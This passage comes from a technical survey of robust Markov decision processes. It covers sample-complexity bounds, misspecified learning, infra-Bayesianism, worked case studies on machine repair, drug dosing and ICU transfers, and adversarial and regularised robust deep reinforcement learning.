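- at least (1 + ρ/(1 − γ)) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) for a ball in the chi-square divergence, Σ (p(s′) − p̂(s′))² / p̂(s′). The known algorithm's requirement has the larger of ρ and √ρ in place of ρ.

The total-variation and chi-square results come from *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The table shows what they imply for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, where no policy can earn more than 100. An ordinary MDP needs about 1 million samples per state-action pair.

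| Radius ρ | Total variation | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 million | 2 to 11 million |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 11 to 33 million |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 51 to 72 million |

(The two distances use different units, so each column is comparable with the ordinary MDP but not with the other column.)

None of these numbers grows with S, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas the confidence radius required 70 million samples per pair for a million states. This is because a small L1 radius requires accurate probabilities for every possible event, while finding a good policy only requires accurate averages of future values.

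Robustness can make learning easier because it narrows the range of values. In a total-variation ball, nature can always move a share ρ of the probability to the worst state. A good state therefore cannot be worth much more than a bad one, because the agent will soon land in the bad one. The gap between the highest and lowest robust values is at most 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ρ)). For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1 that is 9.2, compared with up to 100 in an ordinary MDP. Smaller differences in value mean less noise in each estimated average. This makes the best *robust* policy easier to find, but it does not show how much reward that policy earns in the real environment.

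The chi-square ball has the opposite effect because its shape depends on the nominal probabilities. With a radius of 1, nature can raise the probability of an accident from a nominal 0.001 to 0.033, but it cannot raise a nominal probability of 0. The planner therefore needs enough data to distinguish 0.001 from 0. In a total-variation ball, mistaking 0.001 for 0 would change the worst-case probability by only 0.001.

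Results for KL balls are less complete. An early bound, in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021), contained the factor exp(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 10⁴³ for γ = 0.99. Yang and colleagues replaced it with a polynomial bound proportional to S²A / (ε² ρ² q² (1 − γ)⁴), where q is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. If q is 0.001, then 1/q² is a million. They gave no explicit lower bound for this case, so it is unclear how much of the 1/q² factor is necessary.

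The upper bounds on sample size are larger for s-rectangular sets than for (s,a)-rectangular sets, by a factor of A, the number of actions, for L1 and KL balls and A² for chi-square balls. With an s-rectangular set, the best policy may have to randomise, so the proof has to cover many more policies. Because these are only upper bounds, they do not prove that s-rectangular sets require more data.

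### What each distance allows

*Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers total variation, chi-square, KL and Wasserstein balls. The table compares the first three, with each radius set so that nature can raise the probability that the risky action breaks the machine from 0.05 to 0.10. It shows how far nature can raise smaller nominal probabilities with the same radii.

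| Nominal probability of a breakdown | Total variation, radius 0.05 | Chi-square, radius 0.053 | KL, radius 0.021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

A total-variation ball allows the same absolute change in probability for every event. Chi-square and KL balls measure changes relative to the nominal probability, so they allow only small absolute changes for rare events. They allow none for events with a nominal probability of zero, because both divergences divide by that probability.

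This is a serious problem if the nominal model consists of observed frequencies. Suppose an accident has a probability of 0.001 per trip. A record of 1,000 trips contains no accident with probability 0.37, and in that case every KL or chi-square ball around the observed frequencies excludes the true distribution. So no finite radius gives 95 per cent confidence.

One remedy is the Burg entropy, which is infinite only if a candidate distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that was observed. After 1,000 trips without an accident, a Burg ball of radius 0.003 allows accident probabilities up to about 0.003. This is also the standard 95 per cent upper limit, since at that probability 1,000 trips would pass without an accident only about 5 per cent of the time. Another remedy is to give every outcome a small positive nominal probability, though the planner then has to decide how small.

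The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is probability multiplied by the distance it moves. Suppose "worn" is at distance 1 from "working", and "broken" is at distance 10. With a radius of 0.05, nature can move 0.05 of probability from "working" to "worn" but only 0.005 to "broken". A Wasserstein set suits errors in a robot's position, where small errors are more likely than large ones. It can also include outcomes that never appeared in the data. But the planner must supply the distances between states, and there may be no natural distance between, say, a paid invoice and a deleted file.

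### When the truth lies outside the set

Suppose the true kernel P* is not in U, but some kernel P in U is within total variation d of it for every state and action. Let rewards lie between 0 and Rmax and depend only on the current state and action. The following argument bounds how far the robust policy's value under P* can fall below its worst-case value over U.

Let v and v* be the values of the policy under P and P*, and let Δ be the largest difference between them in any state. The two environments give the same immediate reward, so the difference comes entirely from the next state, for two reasons. The next state has a different distribution, which changes the average of v by at most d times the range of v, and so by at most d·Rmax/(1 − γ). The value of the next state also differs, by at most Δ. Discounting both parts by one step gives

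Δ ≤ γ · d · Rmax/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and therefore Δ ≤ γ · d · Rmax / (1 − γ)².

The policy earns at least its floor under P, so under P* it earns at least the floor minus this amount. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, this amount is 99·Rmax, and no policy can earn more than 100·Rmax. An error of one percentage point outside the set can therefore make the guarantee from this bound almost worthless.

The argument is a form of the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Kearns and Singh. The bound grows with the square of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), for errors in the transitions, but only linearly for errors in the rewards. A reward error of 0.01·Rmax at every step would lead to a total loss of at most Rmax.

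Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the bound counts some probability more than once. It allows the model to misplace another share d of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than 100 per cent. They instead track the overlap between the two distributions over states, meaning the probability that they have in common. At least a share 1 − d of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − d)^t remains after t steps. This gives

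Δ ≤ Rmax · [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)) ],

which is about 50·Rmax in the example instead of 99·Rmax. Doubling it gives the bound of Mastin and Jaillet on the loss compared with the truly optimal policy.

No smaller bound is possible in general. Imagine a machine that earns 1 per period and has never broken in the owner's records. A KL ball around those records contains only one kernel, in which the machine works forever, so with γ = 0.99 the floor is 100. If the machine actually breaks with probability 0.01 per period, the owner earns 50.25. The shortfall of 49.75 is exactly the loss that the improved bound allows, and a larger KL radius would not have changed the plan. A total-variation ball of radius 0.01 would have given the correct floor of 50.25.

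The same calculation covers events missing from the model. The planner can add one state, "anything else", and let d be the probability of entering it at each step. The bound still applies if the model is otherwise correct and rewards are never negative. An agent with a horizon of 100 steps that meets something unforeseen once in 100 steps could lose half of the attainable value.

The condition that d holds for *every* state and action is demanding. Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that realistic approximations tend to work well in some regions and break down in others. A second version of the simulation lemma in the survey instead uses the model's error on the data-collecting policy, plus a term for how much the new policy differs from that policy. This is more realistic, but an optimised policy may lead the agent exactly where data are scarce.

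### Agents whose every model is wrong

*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) studies an agent that keeps learning when none of its candidate models is true. The agent is unsure which candidate is right but certain that one of them is. It starts with a prior over the candidates, updates it by Bayes' rule after every transition, and maximises its expected discounted reward rather than planning for the worst case.

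If its behaviour settles down, its beliefs concentrate on the candidates that fit the data best. The measure of fit is the KL divergence from the true kernel to the candidate, averaged over states and actions according to how often the agent encounters them. These frequencies depend on the agent's policy, and the policy depends on its beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo therefore look for a fixed point, which they call a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It has three conditions:

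- the policy is optimal given the agent's beliefs;
- the beliefs give positive probability only to the best-fitting candidates;
- the frequencies are those that the policy produces under the *true* kernel.

In their main example, a monopolist chooses between a low and a high price. A sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely, but every model the monopolist considers has a fixed probability of a sale at each price. Suppose the prices are 2 and 3, and that after a sale the next customer buys with probability 0.8 at the low price and 0.7 at the high one. After a failed sale, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2.

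The best policy is to charge the high price after a sale and the low price otherwise, which earns 1.69 per period on average. The misspecified monopolist sees no reason to do this. When it charges the high price more often, it sells less often, and customers who follow a failed sale are especially unlikely to pay the high price, so the high price begins to look worse. The process balances when the monopolist randomly charges the high price 89 per cent of the time. It then observes average sale rates of 0.63 at the low price and 0.42 at the high price, so each price appears to earn 1.27 per period. Both averages are correct and more data of the same kind would only confirm them, so the monopolist loses a quarter of the attainable profit indefinitely.

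Always charging the high price is also an equilibrium if the monopolist believes that nobody would buy at the low price, because it then never tests that belief. Esponda and Pouzo define a refinement that excludes such cases by requiring beliefs to hold up under a little experimentation. The 89 per cent equilibrium meets this requirement, so exploration does not correct the error in this problem.

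Another example is a worker who does not realise that layoffs happen mostly when jobs are scarce. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely. In good times, the worker has a 2 per cent chance of being fired and, if unemployed, a 60 per cent chance of an offer. In bad times, the figures are 10 and 20 per cent. The average chance of an offer is 40 per cent, but right after a layoff it is only 27 per cent. A worker who searches mainly after layoffs becomes too pessimistic and accepts wages that are too low.

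Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists in finite problems under mild conditions. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and Ghosh, 2022) extends the result to many infinite problems. One condition in the finite case is that the agent's candidate models include some that give positive probability to everything that can happen. Otherwise the KL divergence can be infinite, as it was for the unseen accident. The existence theorem therefore covers agents that misjudge or overlook connections between events, but not agents whose models all rule out a bridge collapse that could happen.

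The theory also does not show that behaviour always settles down. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent is sure that it lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time. Both candidates fit equally badly. Ten more heads than tails make the odds 59,049 to 1 in favour of three quarters, and a later run of tails can reverse them. The agent therefore keeps switching between being nearly certain of one false candidate and nearly certain of the other. For patient agents, the link between learning and equilibrium requires the further assumption that in the long run the agent expects to learn nothing more.

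### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents in this position, as part of AI alignment research. The founding text is *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which they signed as Diffractor and Vanessa. They argue that an agent in the real world can never have a true and complete model, because the world contains the agent and perhaps other agents that are even more complex. But the world may have simple properties that an agent can learn. In their example, an agent might learn that every second bit of a sequence is 0 without being able to predict the other bits.

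A hypothesis in this theory is therefore the set of all environments that have a certain property. The agent evaluates a policy by its worst expected reward over the set, and nature is called Murphy. The theory starts from an older idea in imprecise probability, the credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents one belief. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates it with two urns. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and the mixture in the second is unknown. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour must treat the urns alike, but an agent with a credal set can give the second urn an interval of probabilities for red and prefer to bet on the first.

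Credal sets are not enough for an agent that acts over time, because updating them can make it abandon a good plan. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with an example in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for naming the side it sees and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns ½ after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

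The best deterministic plan is to say "tails" every time. It earns 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so it guarantees 0.5. Naming the correct side every time would guarantee only 0.25. But if the agent plans again after the coin lands heads, each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its original plan.

The agent no longer counts the value of the branch that did not happen. The possibility of tails contributed 0.5 to the expected reward in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Infra-Bayesian updating keeps this contribution as an offset, an extra number attached to each environment, so the agent still prefers "tails". *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies this offset as the difference between the theory and a direct use of credal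 sets.

As with the reversible lane, the problem is that one unknown links several states. Dynamic programming would take separate worst cases after heads and after tails, and guarantee only 0.25 with deterministic policies. The offset preserves the link and the higher guarantee, but the agent has to carry more information from one step to the next.

The framework can also represent environments that contain a predictor of the agent's policy. Diffractor and Vanessa include one environment for each possible prediction and give an enormous reward for any action that contradicts that environment's prediction. Murphy, the adversary that minimizes the agent's reward, therefore always picks an environment in which the prediction is right.

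### Learning which set is true

Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for agents of this kind. In each round, the agent chooses an action, and nature chooses the distribution of the outcome from a set that depends on the action. The agent does not know these sets, only a list of hypotheses about them. Nature may choose differently in every round and may react to everything that has happened so far. The regret after T rounds is

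T · (the best worst-case expected reward under the true hypothesis) − (expected total reward).

One example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but people may behave differently from day to day and respond to what the robot did before. The robot can learn the limits of their behaviour even if it cannot predict what they will do.

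Learning doesn't improve the agent's worst case when nature can change the kernel within a known rectangular set, but it is useful when the set is unknown, because the agent can find out what nature is unable to do. Several hypotheses about the set may be true at once. For example, if a road is clear on at least 80 per cent of days, it is also clear on at least 60 per cent. If the agent has low regret under every hypothesis, it earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

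For tasks with S states and A actions that repeat in episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy bound the regret over T episodes by H·√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was H²·(SAT²)^⅓. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, the new bound is about 0.7 million and the old one 3.7 million, ignoring logarithmic factors, out of a possible total reward of 10 million.

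One of the hypotheses must still be true, but this is a weaker requirement than before because a hypothesis can leave most of the environment unspecified. Including the set of all environments as a hypothesis always meets the requirement, but the guarantee for that hypothesis is usually worthless. The useful guarantees come from narrower hypotheses, which can be false.

The decision rule can also be extremely cautious, because it ignores how plausible the members of a set are. If the credal set allows any share of red balls from 0 to 100 per cent, the agent refuses to risk one dollar on red even for a prize of a million. A Bayesian would object that the agent is ignoring what it knows about urns. A defender can reply that an agent that knows more should use a smaller set, but then choosing the set is as hard as choosing a prior.

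Regret against a worst-case value is also a lenient standard, because that value is easier to compete with than the best choice in hindsight, as *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out. Appel and Kosoy answer that the stricter standard cannot be met in general, since for some robust MDPs regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

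The most practical objection is that Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is computationally inefficient, as they concede. They also concede that their upper and lower bounds do not match, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T with only polynomial factors in H, S and A. Their bound for episodic tasks assumes a finite table of states, which an agent on the open web does not have.

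## Computed case studies of how cautious robust policies are

Suppose a task needs two steps to work. The first works with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is unknown but lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At the nominal value of 0.5, the task succeeds with probability 0.25. The true worst case is 0.24, at either end of the range. But a rectangular set lets the two probabilities vary independently, so both can be 0.4, and the worst case falls to 0.16. If five such pairs have to succeed in a row, the true worst case is 82 per cent of the nominal probability, and the rectangular one is 11 per cent.

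A bound that is too low does harm only if it changes the plan. Suppose success earns a reward of 1. If the alternative is a certain reward of 0.1, a planner using the rectangular set still attempts the two-step task, which is the right choice. If the alternative is a certain reward of 0.2, the planner takes it and gives up at least 0.04 in expected reward, whatever p is.

To judge a robust policy, we need to know how much less reward it earns than the ordinary policy under the nominal model, and how much more it earns in the worst case. Engineers call the first difference the price of robustness, a term that *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) traces to Bertsimas and Sim.

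### Machine replacement and drug doses

In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) measured both on two small problems. The first involves a machine with eight states of wear and two repair states. The machine earns 20 per period in the first seven states of wear, nothing in the eighth, 18 in normal repair and 10 in long repair. Each period, the owner orders a repair or does nothing. The discount factor is 0.8, and all ten states are equally likely at the start.

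Goyal and Grand-Clement took the nominal kernel as given and assumed that no single probability in it was wrong by more than τ, for which they tried 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09. They then built two uncertainty sets:

- *A factor set, which is r-rectangular.* They approximated the 20 transition distributions (one for each state and action) as mixtures of 12 factors, with errors of at most 0.00025. Nature may change each factor separately, by at most τ in any one probability and √10 · τ, or 3.16τ, in total.
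- *An s-rectangular set.* Nature may change the distributions in each state separately, again by at most τ in any one probability. The total, summed over both actions, may not exceed √20 · τ, or 4.47τ.

The rewards are scaled so that the ordinary policy, the best one for the nominal kernel, has a value of 100. Its worst-case value falls to between 94.4 and 90.0 over the factor set, depending on τ, and between 91.7 and 85.5 over the s-rectangular set.

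In the second problem, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient in one of five health states. The doses earn 10, 8 and 6 per period, so the rewards favour less invasive treatment. A sixth state, death, earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.95. The ordinary policy is far more fragile here. Its worst-case value ranges from 50.3 to 35.6 over the factor set and from 45.8 to 31.5 over the s-rectangular set.

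A rough calculation explains most of this. With a discount factor of 0.95, a patient who never dies lives for 20 discounted periods. That number falls to 10.3 if the risk of death is 0.05 per period, and to 7.4 if the risk is 0.09. Small errors do a lot of harm when they lead to a state that the patient can't leave.

The next table shows the losses and gains from the robust policies. The first number in each cell is the loss under the nominal kernel compared with the ordinary policy. The second is the gain in worst-case value over the set for which the policy is optimal.

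| Problem and set | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, factor set | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Machine, s-rectangular set | 0.72 / 0.16 | 1.47 / 0.53 | 2.19 / 1.16 |
| Drug dose, factor set | 0 / 0 | 7.08 / 0.55 | 7.08 / 0.93 |
| Drug dose, s-rectangular set | 8.52 / 6.34 | 8.65 / 7.02 | 10.44 / 7.18 |

In the machine problem, planning for the worst case over the factor set lowered the guaranteed return, but the ordinary policy remained the best one at every radius. The policy for the s-rectangular set always randomised, which Goyal and Grand-Clement consider hard to interpret and implement, and it gave up more than it gained.

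In the drug-dose results, the factor set does worse than its reputation suggests. At the two larger radii, its policy loses seven points under the nominal kernel and gains less than one in the worst case. The s-rectangular policy loses a little more under the nominal kernel but gains about seven points in the worst case.

The true kernel may not be the worst case, so Goyal and Grand-Clement also sampled 10,000 random kernels around the nominal one and averaged each policy's reward. They did this once with errors that follow a factor structure and once with independent errors. Each cell gives the factor policy's average first and the s-rectangular policy's second.

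| Problem and type of error | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, factor errors | 99.9 / 99.2 | 99.9 / 98.4 | 99.9 / 97.7 |
| Machine, independent errors | 98.5 / 97.7 | 98.0 / 96.6 | 97.6 / 95.8 |
| Drug dose, factor errors | 98.7 / 90.2 | 91.6 / 89.5 | 91.3 / 87.3 |
| Drug dose, independent errors | 82.1 / 74.5 | 76.6 / 70.1 | 73.8 / 64.9 |

The factor policy does better in all twelve comparisons, but six of them come from the machine problem, where it is identical to the ordinary policy. Those six show only that the ordinary policy does better than a cautious one when errors are random. The evidence for the factor model comes from the drug-dose results at the larger radii, where its advantage ranges from 2 to 9 points.

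### Why the factor set gave higher floors

Goyal and Grand-Clement describe their model as "significantly less conservative" than earlier ones. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem that an r-rectangular set has the same worst-case values as its sa-rectangular extension when rewards depend only on the current state and action. Both problems meet that condition, so links between the states cannot explain why the worst-case value was higher.

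The choice of sets explains this. Goyal and Grand-Clement compared the factor set with an s-rectangular set of a different size, not with its own extension. In the machine problem, nature can change a factor by at most 3.16τ in total, so no transition distribution moves further than that. In the s-rectangular set, nature can change the transition distributions of each state by 4.47τ in total, and it will apply all of that to one action if the policy always takes that action in that state. That is 1.41 times the factor set's limit, and the ordinary policy loses 1.46 to 1.48 times as much.

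The order of the floors was in fact settled before anyone computed them. Whatever distribution the factor set allows for the chosen action, the s-rectangular set allows too, apart from the small approximation error. A deterministic policy therefore cannot do worse over the factor set. (Strictly speaking, the factor set is not a subset of the other, because nature can move both actions in a state by 3.16τ at once. In general, as *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes, neither kind of set contains the other.)

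So the higher floors come from a smaller allowance for error, and the rectangular extension of the factor set would have given the same floors. A factor model might still help because it has 12 factors to estimate instead of 20 separate distributions, so the same data may give a more precise estimate of each and justify a smaller radius. The experiment does not test this, because both sets use the same τ.

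### Transfers to intensive care

*Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) uses data from 174,632 hospitalisations at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. A risk score, updated every six hours, places each ward patient in one of ten severity classes, and the hospital can move the patient to intensive care early or wait. In the records, 48 per cent of patients who suddenly deteriorated on the ward died. The estimated death rate for patients moved early was 0.09 per cent. But intensive care beds are scarce, so the model assigns a lower reward to early transfers than to recovery on the ward.

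Under certain assumptions, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the best policy moves every patient at or above some severity class to intensive care, and that the robust policy's threshold is never higher than the ordinary policy's. With the hospital data, the threshold was class 6 for the ordinary policy and class 5 for the robust policy.

They obtained that answer with three uncertainty sets. The model has 130 transition probabilities, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that extend only about 0.0001 to 0.002 from the estimates. One set is rectangular and uses each class's own interval. The other two express the kernel through eight factors. The narrow one applies the smallest interval of any class to every factor, and the wide one takes its limits from repeated resampling.

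For each policy and set, Grand-Clément and colleagues found the kernel that was worst for a single patient and used it to simulate a whole hospital. Mortality rose by 18 to 23 per cent with the narrow factor set and by 40 to 50 per cent with either of the other sets. When they drew 20 kernels at random from the confidence intervals, mortality never changed by more than 8.8 per cent, and the average change was 3.8 per cent. They conclude that checking a model with random variations like these, as doctors usually do, can give overly optimistic results.

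The worst kernels in the wide factor set did as much damage as those in the rectangular one. This fits the explanation of the machine results, since the size of the set mattered and the links between classes apparently did not. Some of the damage comes from kernels that the data make unlikely. In one worst case from the wide factor set, 20 of the 130 probabilities lay outside their confidence intervals, one by a factor of about five. But these kernels minimise a single patient's reward, not a hospital's survival rate, so other kernels may raise mortality even more.

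Suppose a hospital manager wants the lowest mortality possible while keeping average occupancy of the intensive care unit at or below 72 per cent. A manager who plans with the nominal kernel picks threshold 5, which transfers 27.1 per cent of patients early, but occupancy would reach 74.0 per cent in a bad case. A manager who plans for the worst kernel in the narrow set picks threshold 6, which keeps occupancy at or below 71.9 per cent but transfers only 10.2 per cent of patients early. In the simulation, fewer early transfers generally mean more deaths.

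Robustness lowered the threshold when the objective was the patient's reward and raised it when the manager had to respect a limit on beds. Which policy counts as cautious in this hospital therefore depends on which bad outcome the decision-maker wants to avoid.

### Cheap protection and expensive optimism

Protecting against the worst case sometimes barely worsens performance under the nominal model. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) studies systems that respond linearly to their controls, with costs that grow with the square of the error. The dynamics are known, but the distributions of the random disturbances and the measurement noise are not. On ten random problems, each with two dimensions and two time steps, the robust controller had much lower worst-case costs than the ordinary one, especially when the set of possible distributions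 had a large radius. Its costs under the nominal distribution were not substantially higher.

The paper calls this surprising. A likely reason is that the noise level in such systems affects only how the controller estimates the state, not the best response to that estimate, so a robust controller has little to change. An uncertain transition kernel affects the consequences of the actions themselves, and there is no reason to expect that protecting against it would sacrifice as little performance.

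In other problems the ordinary plan does very badly. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tests three small models in which the aim is to maximize long-run average reward. In the worst case, the ordinary policies average −2, −1 and 0.1 per period, while the best possible worst-case averages are 0, −0.075 and 0.4. More computation did not help the ordinary method. It converged to the right answer for its reference model, and in two of the three models it chose the risky policy at every computing budget tested. Because these are only three constructed examples, they don't show how common such large gaps are.

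### Who draws the test environments

The researchers in these studies chose the test environments as well as the policies, and both of the usual tests favour one side.

Iyengar's early experiments test policies on the worst kernel in the set that the robust policy was optimised for. This unfairly favours the robust policy, which cannot do worse than the ordinary one on that test. Averaging over random kernels unfairly favours the ordinary policy. Small errors in either direction roughly cancel, so the average reward is close to the reward under the nominal kernel, which the ordinary policy maximises by definition.

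Random sampling also tends to raise probabilities near zero, since they have little room to fall. This is probably why independent errors cut the average reward so sharply in the drug-dose problem, where some of them increase the risk of death. A different sampling method would have given different averages and possibly a different ranking.

The hospital records are real, but all the kernels in the simulation come from them, and none represents a new disease, a change in staffing or a different mix of patients. Grand-Clément and colleagues also chose the rewards by hand and concede that the thresholds depend heavily on those rewards. A more convincing test would estimate the model at some of the hospitals and compare the policies on patients from the others. This would still be a simulation, but the planner would not have chosen the errors in the model.

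### Asking for less than the worst case

The remedies for excessive caution change either what nature may do or what the planner maximises.

**Limits on deviations.** A planner who can observe each departure from the nominal kernel can assume that nature departs from it only a few times in a run. This limit is a poor model of a shared cause, which can change many steps at once. In the five pairs of steps, p = 0.4 changes all ten probabilities, five down and five up. If nature may change only one step, the worst case is 80 per cent of the nominal value. This is close to the true 82 per cent only by coincidence, because the true kernel is not in the set this limit allows.

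**Percentile objectives.** The paper by Delage and Mannor from which the machine-replacement problem comes proposes a different goal. The planner starts with a probability distribution over kernels and looks for the policy with the highest value y such that

Pr( R(π, P) ≥ y ) ≥ 0.95.

Suppose ten steps have success probabilities drawn independently and uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6. The rectangular set now describes the possible kernels exactly, and its worst case is again 11 per cent of the nominal value. But the 5th percentile, which ignores the worst 5 per cent of kernels, is about half the nominal value, because independent errors partly cancel.

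This requires the planner to also assume a distribution over kernels, and the percentile is only as good as that distribution. The percentile also depends on the whole kernel, so the planner generally can't compute it state by state. Ou and Bi describe Xu and Mannor's compromise, the distributionally robust MDP, in which the planner specifies a set of such distributions and plans for the worst of them. Under some assumptions, this reduces to a standard robust MDP, and dynamic programming works again.

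**Minimax regret.** A policy's regret under a kernel is how much less it earns than the best policy for that kernel. A planner who minimises the largest regret in the set therefore considers missed opportunities as well as losses. For the driver whose north road is clear with probability 0.4 to 0.8 (0.6 in the nominal model), the stationary policies compare as follows.

| Share of trips north | Worst-case value | Nominal value | Largest regret |
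|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (best for the nominal model) | 1.89 | 2.84 | 0.95 |
| 75% (smallest largest regret) | 2.13 | 2.61 | 0.71 |
| 50% (best worst case) | 2.37 | 2.37 | 1.42 |

The robust policy has the largest regret of the three because it tosses a coin even when the north road is clear four times out of five. The regret policy recovers half of what the robust policy loses under the nominal model, but it is harder to compute in general. Because the benchmark is a different policy for each kernel, one can no longer find the worst transitions one state at a time, even in a rectangular set.

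The simplest remedy is to solve the problem for several radii and keep the policy that performs best on held-out data. In small problems, the radii often produce only a few different policies. The owner of the breakable machine, for example, changes plan at only one radius. In the hospital study, three quite different sets led to the same threshold.

A radius chosen for its results no longer comes with a confidence level, and testing on data held back from last year cannot detect what has changed since. The planner can still keep a floor, because the original confidence set gives one for every policy at once. The planner can choose a policy by regret or by tuning, then compute its worst case over that set. The driver who goes north three times out of four has a floor of 2.13, which is lower than the 2.37 for the driver who tosses a coin but holds with the same confidence.

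## Experiments with robust deep reinforcement learning

The case studies used small tables of states, for which a computer can run exact robust value iteration. A simulated walking robot has a continuous state of a dozen or more joint angles and velocities, and its policy is a neural network with thousands of weights. No practical method finds the exact worst kernel for such a policy. Researchers instead seek robustness by training a second network as an opponent, adding noise, or subtracting a penalty from the objective.

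These substitutes lose the guarantee of exact planning, which gives a lower bound on the agent's return under every kernel in the set. A trained opponent finds a harmful kernel that may not be the worst one, so the agent's return against it is only an upper bound on the robust value. For example, if the driver always goes north and p can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, the robust value is 1.89, but the driver earns 2.37 against an opponent whose training stalls at p = 0.5. The theorems still help in choosing which methods to try, but how well those methods work can only be found by testing them.

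### Training against an opponent

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treated modelling errors as extra forces on a robot. Higher friction, for example, amounts to a force at the points of contact. They let an opponent push the robot at chosen points, such as its feet, instead of listing every parameter that might differ in reality. The opponent's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Training alternates between improving the agent and improving the opponent, with the other held fixed. The limit on the opponent's force serves as the radius.

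With finitely many states and actions, this game is a robust MDP. The agent and the opponent both see the state and act at the same time, so the opponent's choice of forces in a state determines the transitions for all the agent's actions together. The uncertainty set is s-rectangular because the opponent can choose differently in every state, and convex because it may randomise. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), a recent version of the method, notes that the finite game always has an equilibrium, a pair of policies that are best replies to each other. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) points out that finding an equilibrium with neural networks can be prohibitively hard, because the objective is far from convex for one side and far from concave for the other.

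Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and trained 50 policies for each. In the unperturbed simulator, the best adversarially trained policy scored 5,444 on the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, compared with 5,093 for ordinary training, and 5,854 compared with 5,418 on the walker Walker2d. On the other three robots, the two methods were within about one per cent of each other. The adversarially trained policies also did better at most of the altered masses and friction coefficients, though neither had been varied during training. In a harder test, Pinto and colleagues froze each finished policy and trained a new opponent against it. The adversarially trained policies did better there too, but they had already trained against forces of the same kind.

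An opponent that is too strong prevents the agent from learning. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that the opponent's best move is almost always the largest disturbance available, and therefore gives the opponent an additional reward for weak disturbances. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* gives both sides a bonus for acting randomly. Both changes make training easier, but the opponent is no longer trained only to find the worst case.

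### Robustness as a penalty

Some robust problems can be solved without an opponent because the worst case has a formula. Suppose the transitions are known, but the rewards in each state may change by a vector of length at most α. The worst change lowers the expected reward in state s by α‖π(s)‖, where ‖π(s)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. This norm is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.71 for one that chooses between two actions with equal probability. With α = 0.1, the first policy loses 0.1 per step and the second about 0.071. Robust planning is then the same as ordinary planning with a penalty on predictable behaviour. Penalties of this kind, called regularisation, were already common in reinforcement learning for other reasons.

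Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove this equivalence and extend it to uncertain transitions. If nature may also change the transition probabilities in each state by a vector of length at most β, the penalty becomes

‖π(s)‖ · (α + γβ‖v‖),

where v is the value function. In a maze with 25 cells, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a solver for nature's problem, and both gave the same values.

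For uncertain transitions, the set must be s-rectangular, with one ball for each state. The formula also allows "kernels" whose probabilities are negative or do not add up to 1, which makes the method more cautious than the genuine kernels in the set require. For example, if every state has the same value, moving probability between states does no harm, but the penalty is still positive.

Derman and colleagues also put two limits on β so that repeated substitution converges. The first is just under (1 − γ) / (γ√S), which is about 0.0001 for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 states. The second, whose meaning they describe as unclear, works out to the smallest nominal transition probability from the state. In a maze, most cells cannot be reached in a single step, so that probability is zero and no positive β meets the condition.

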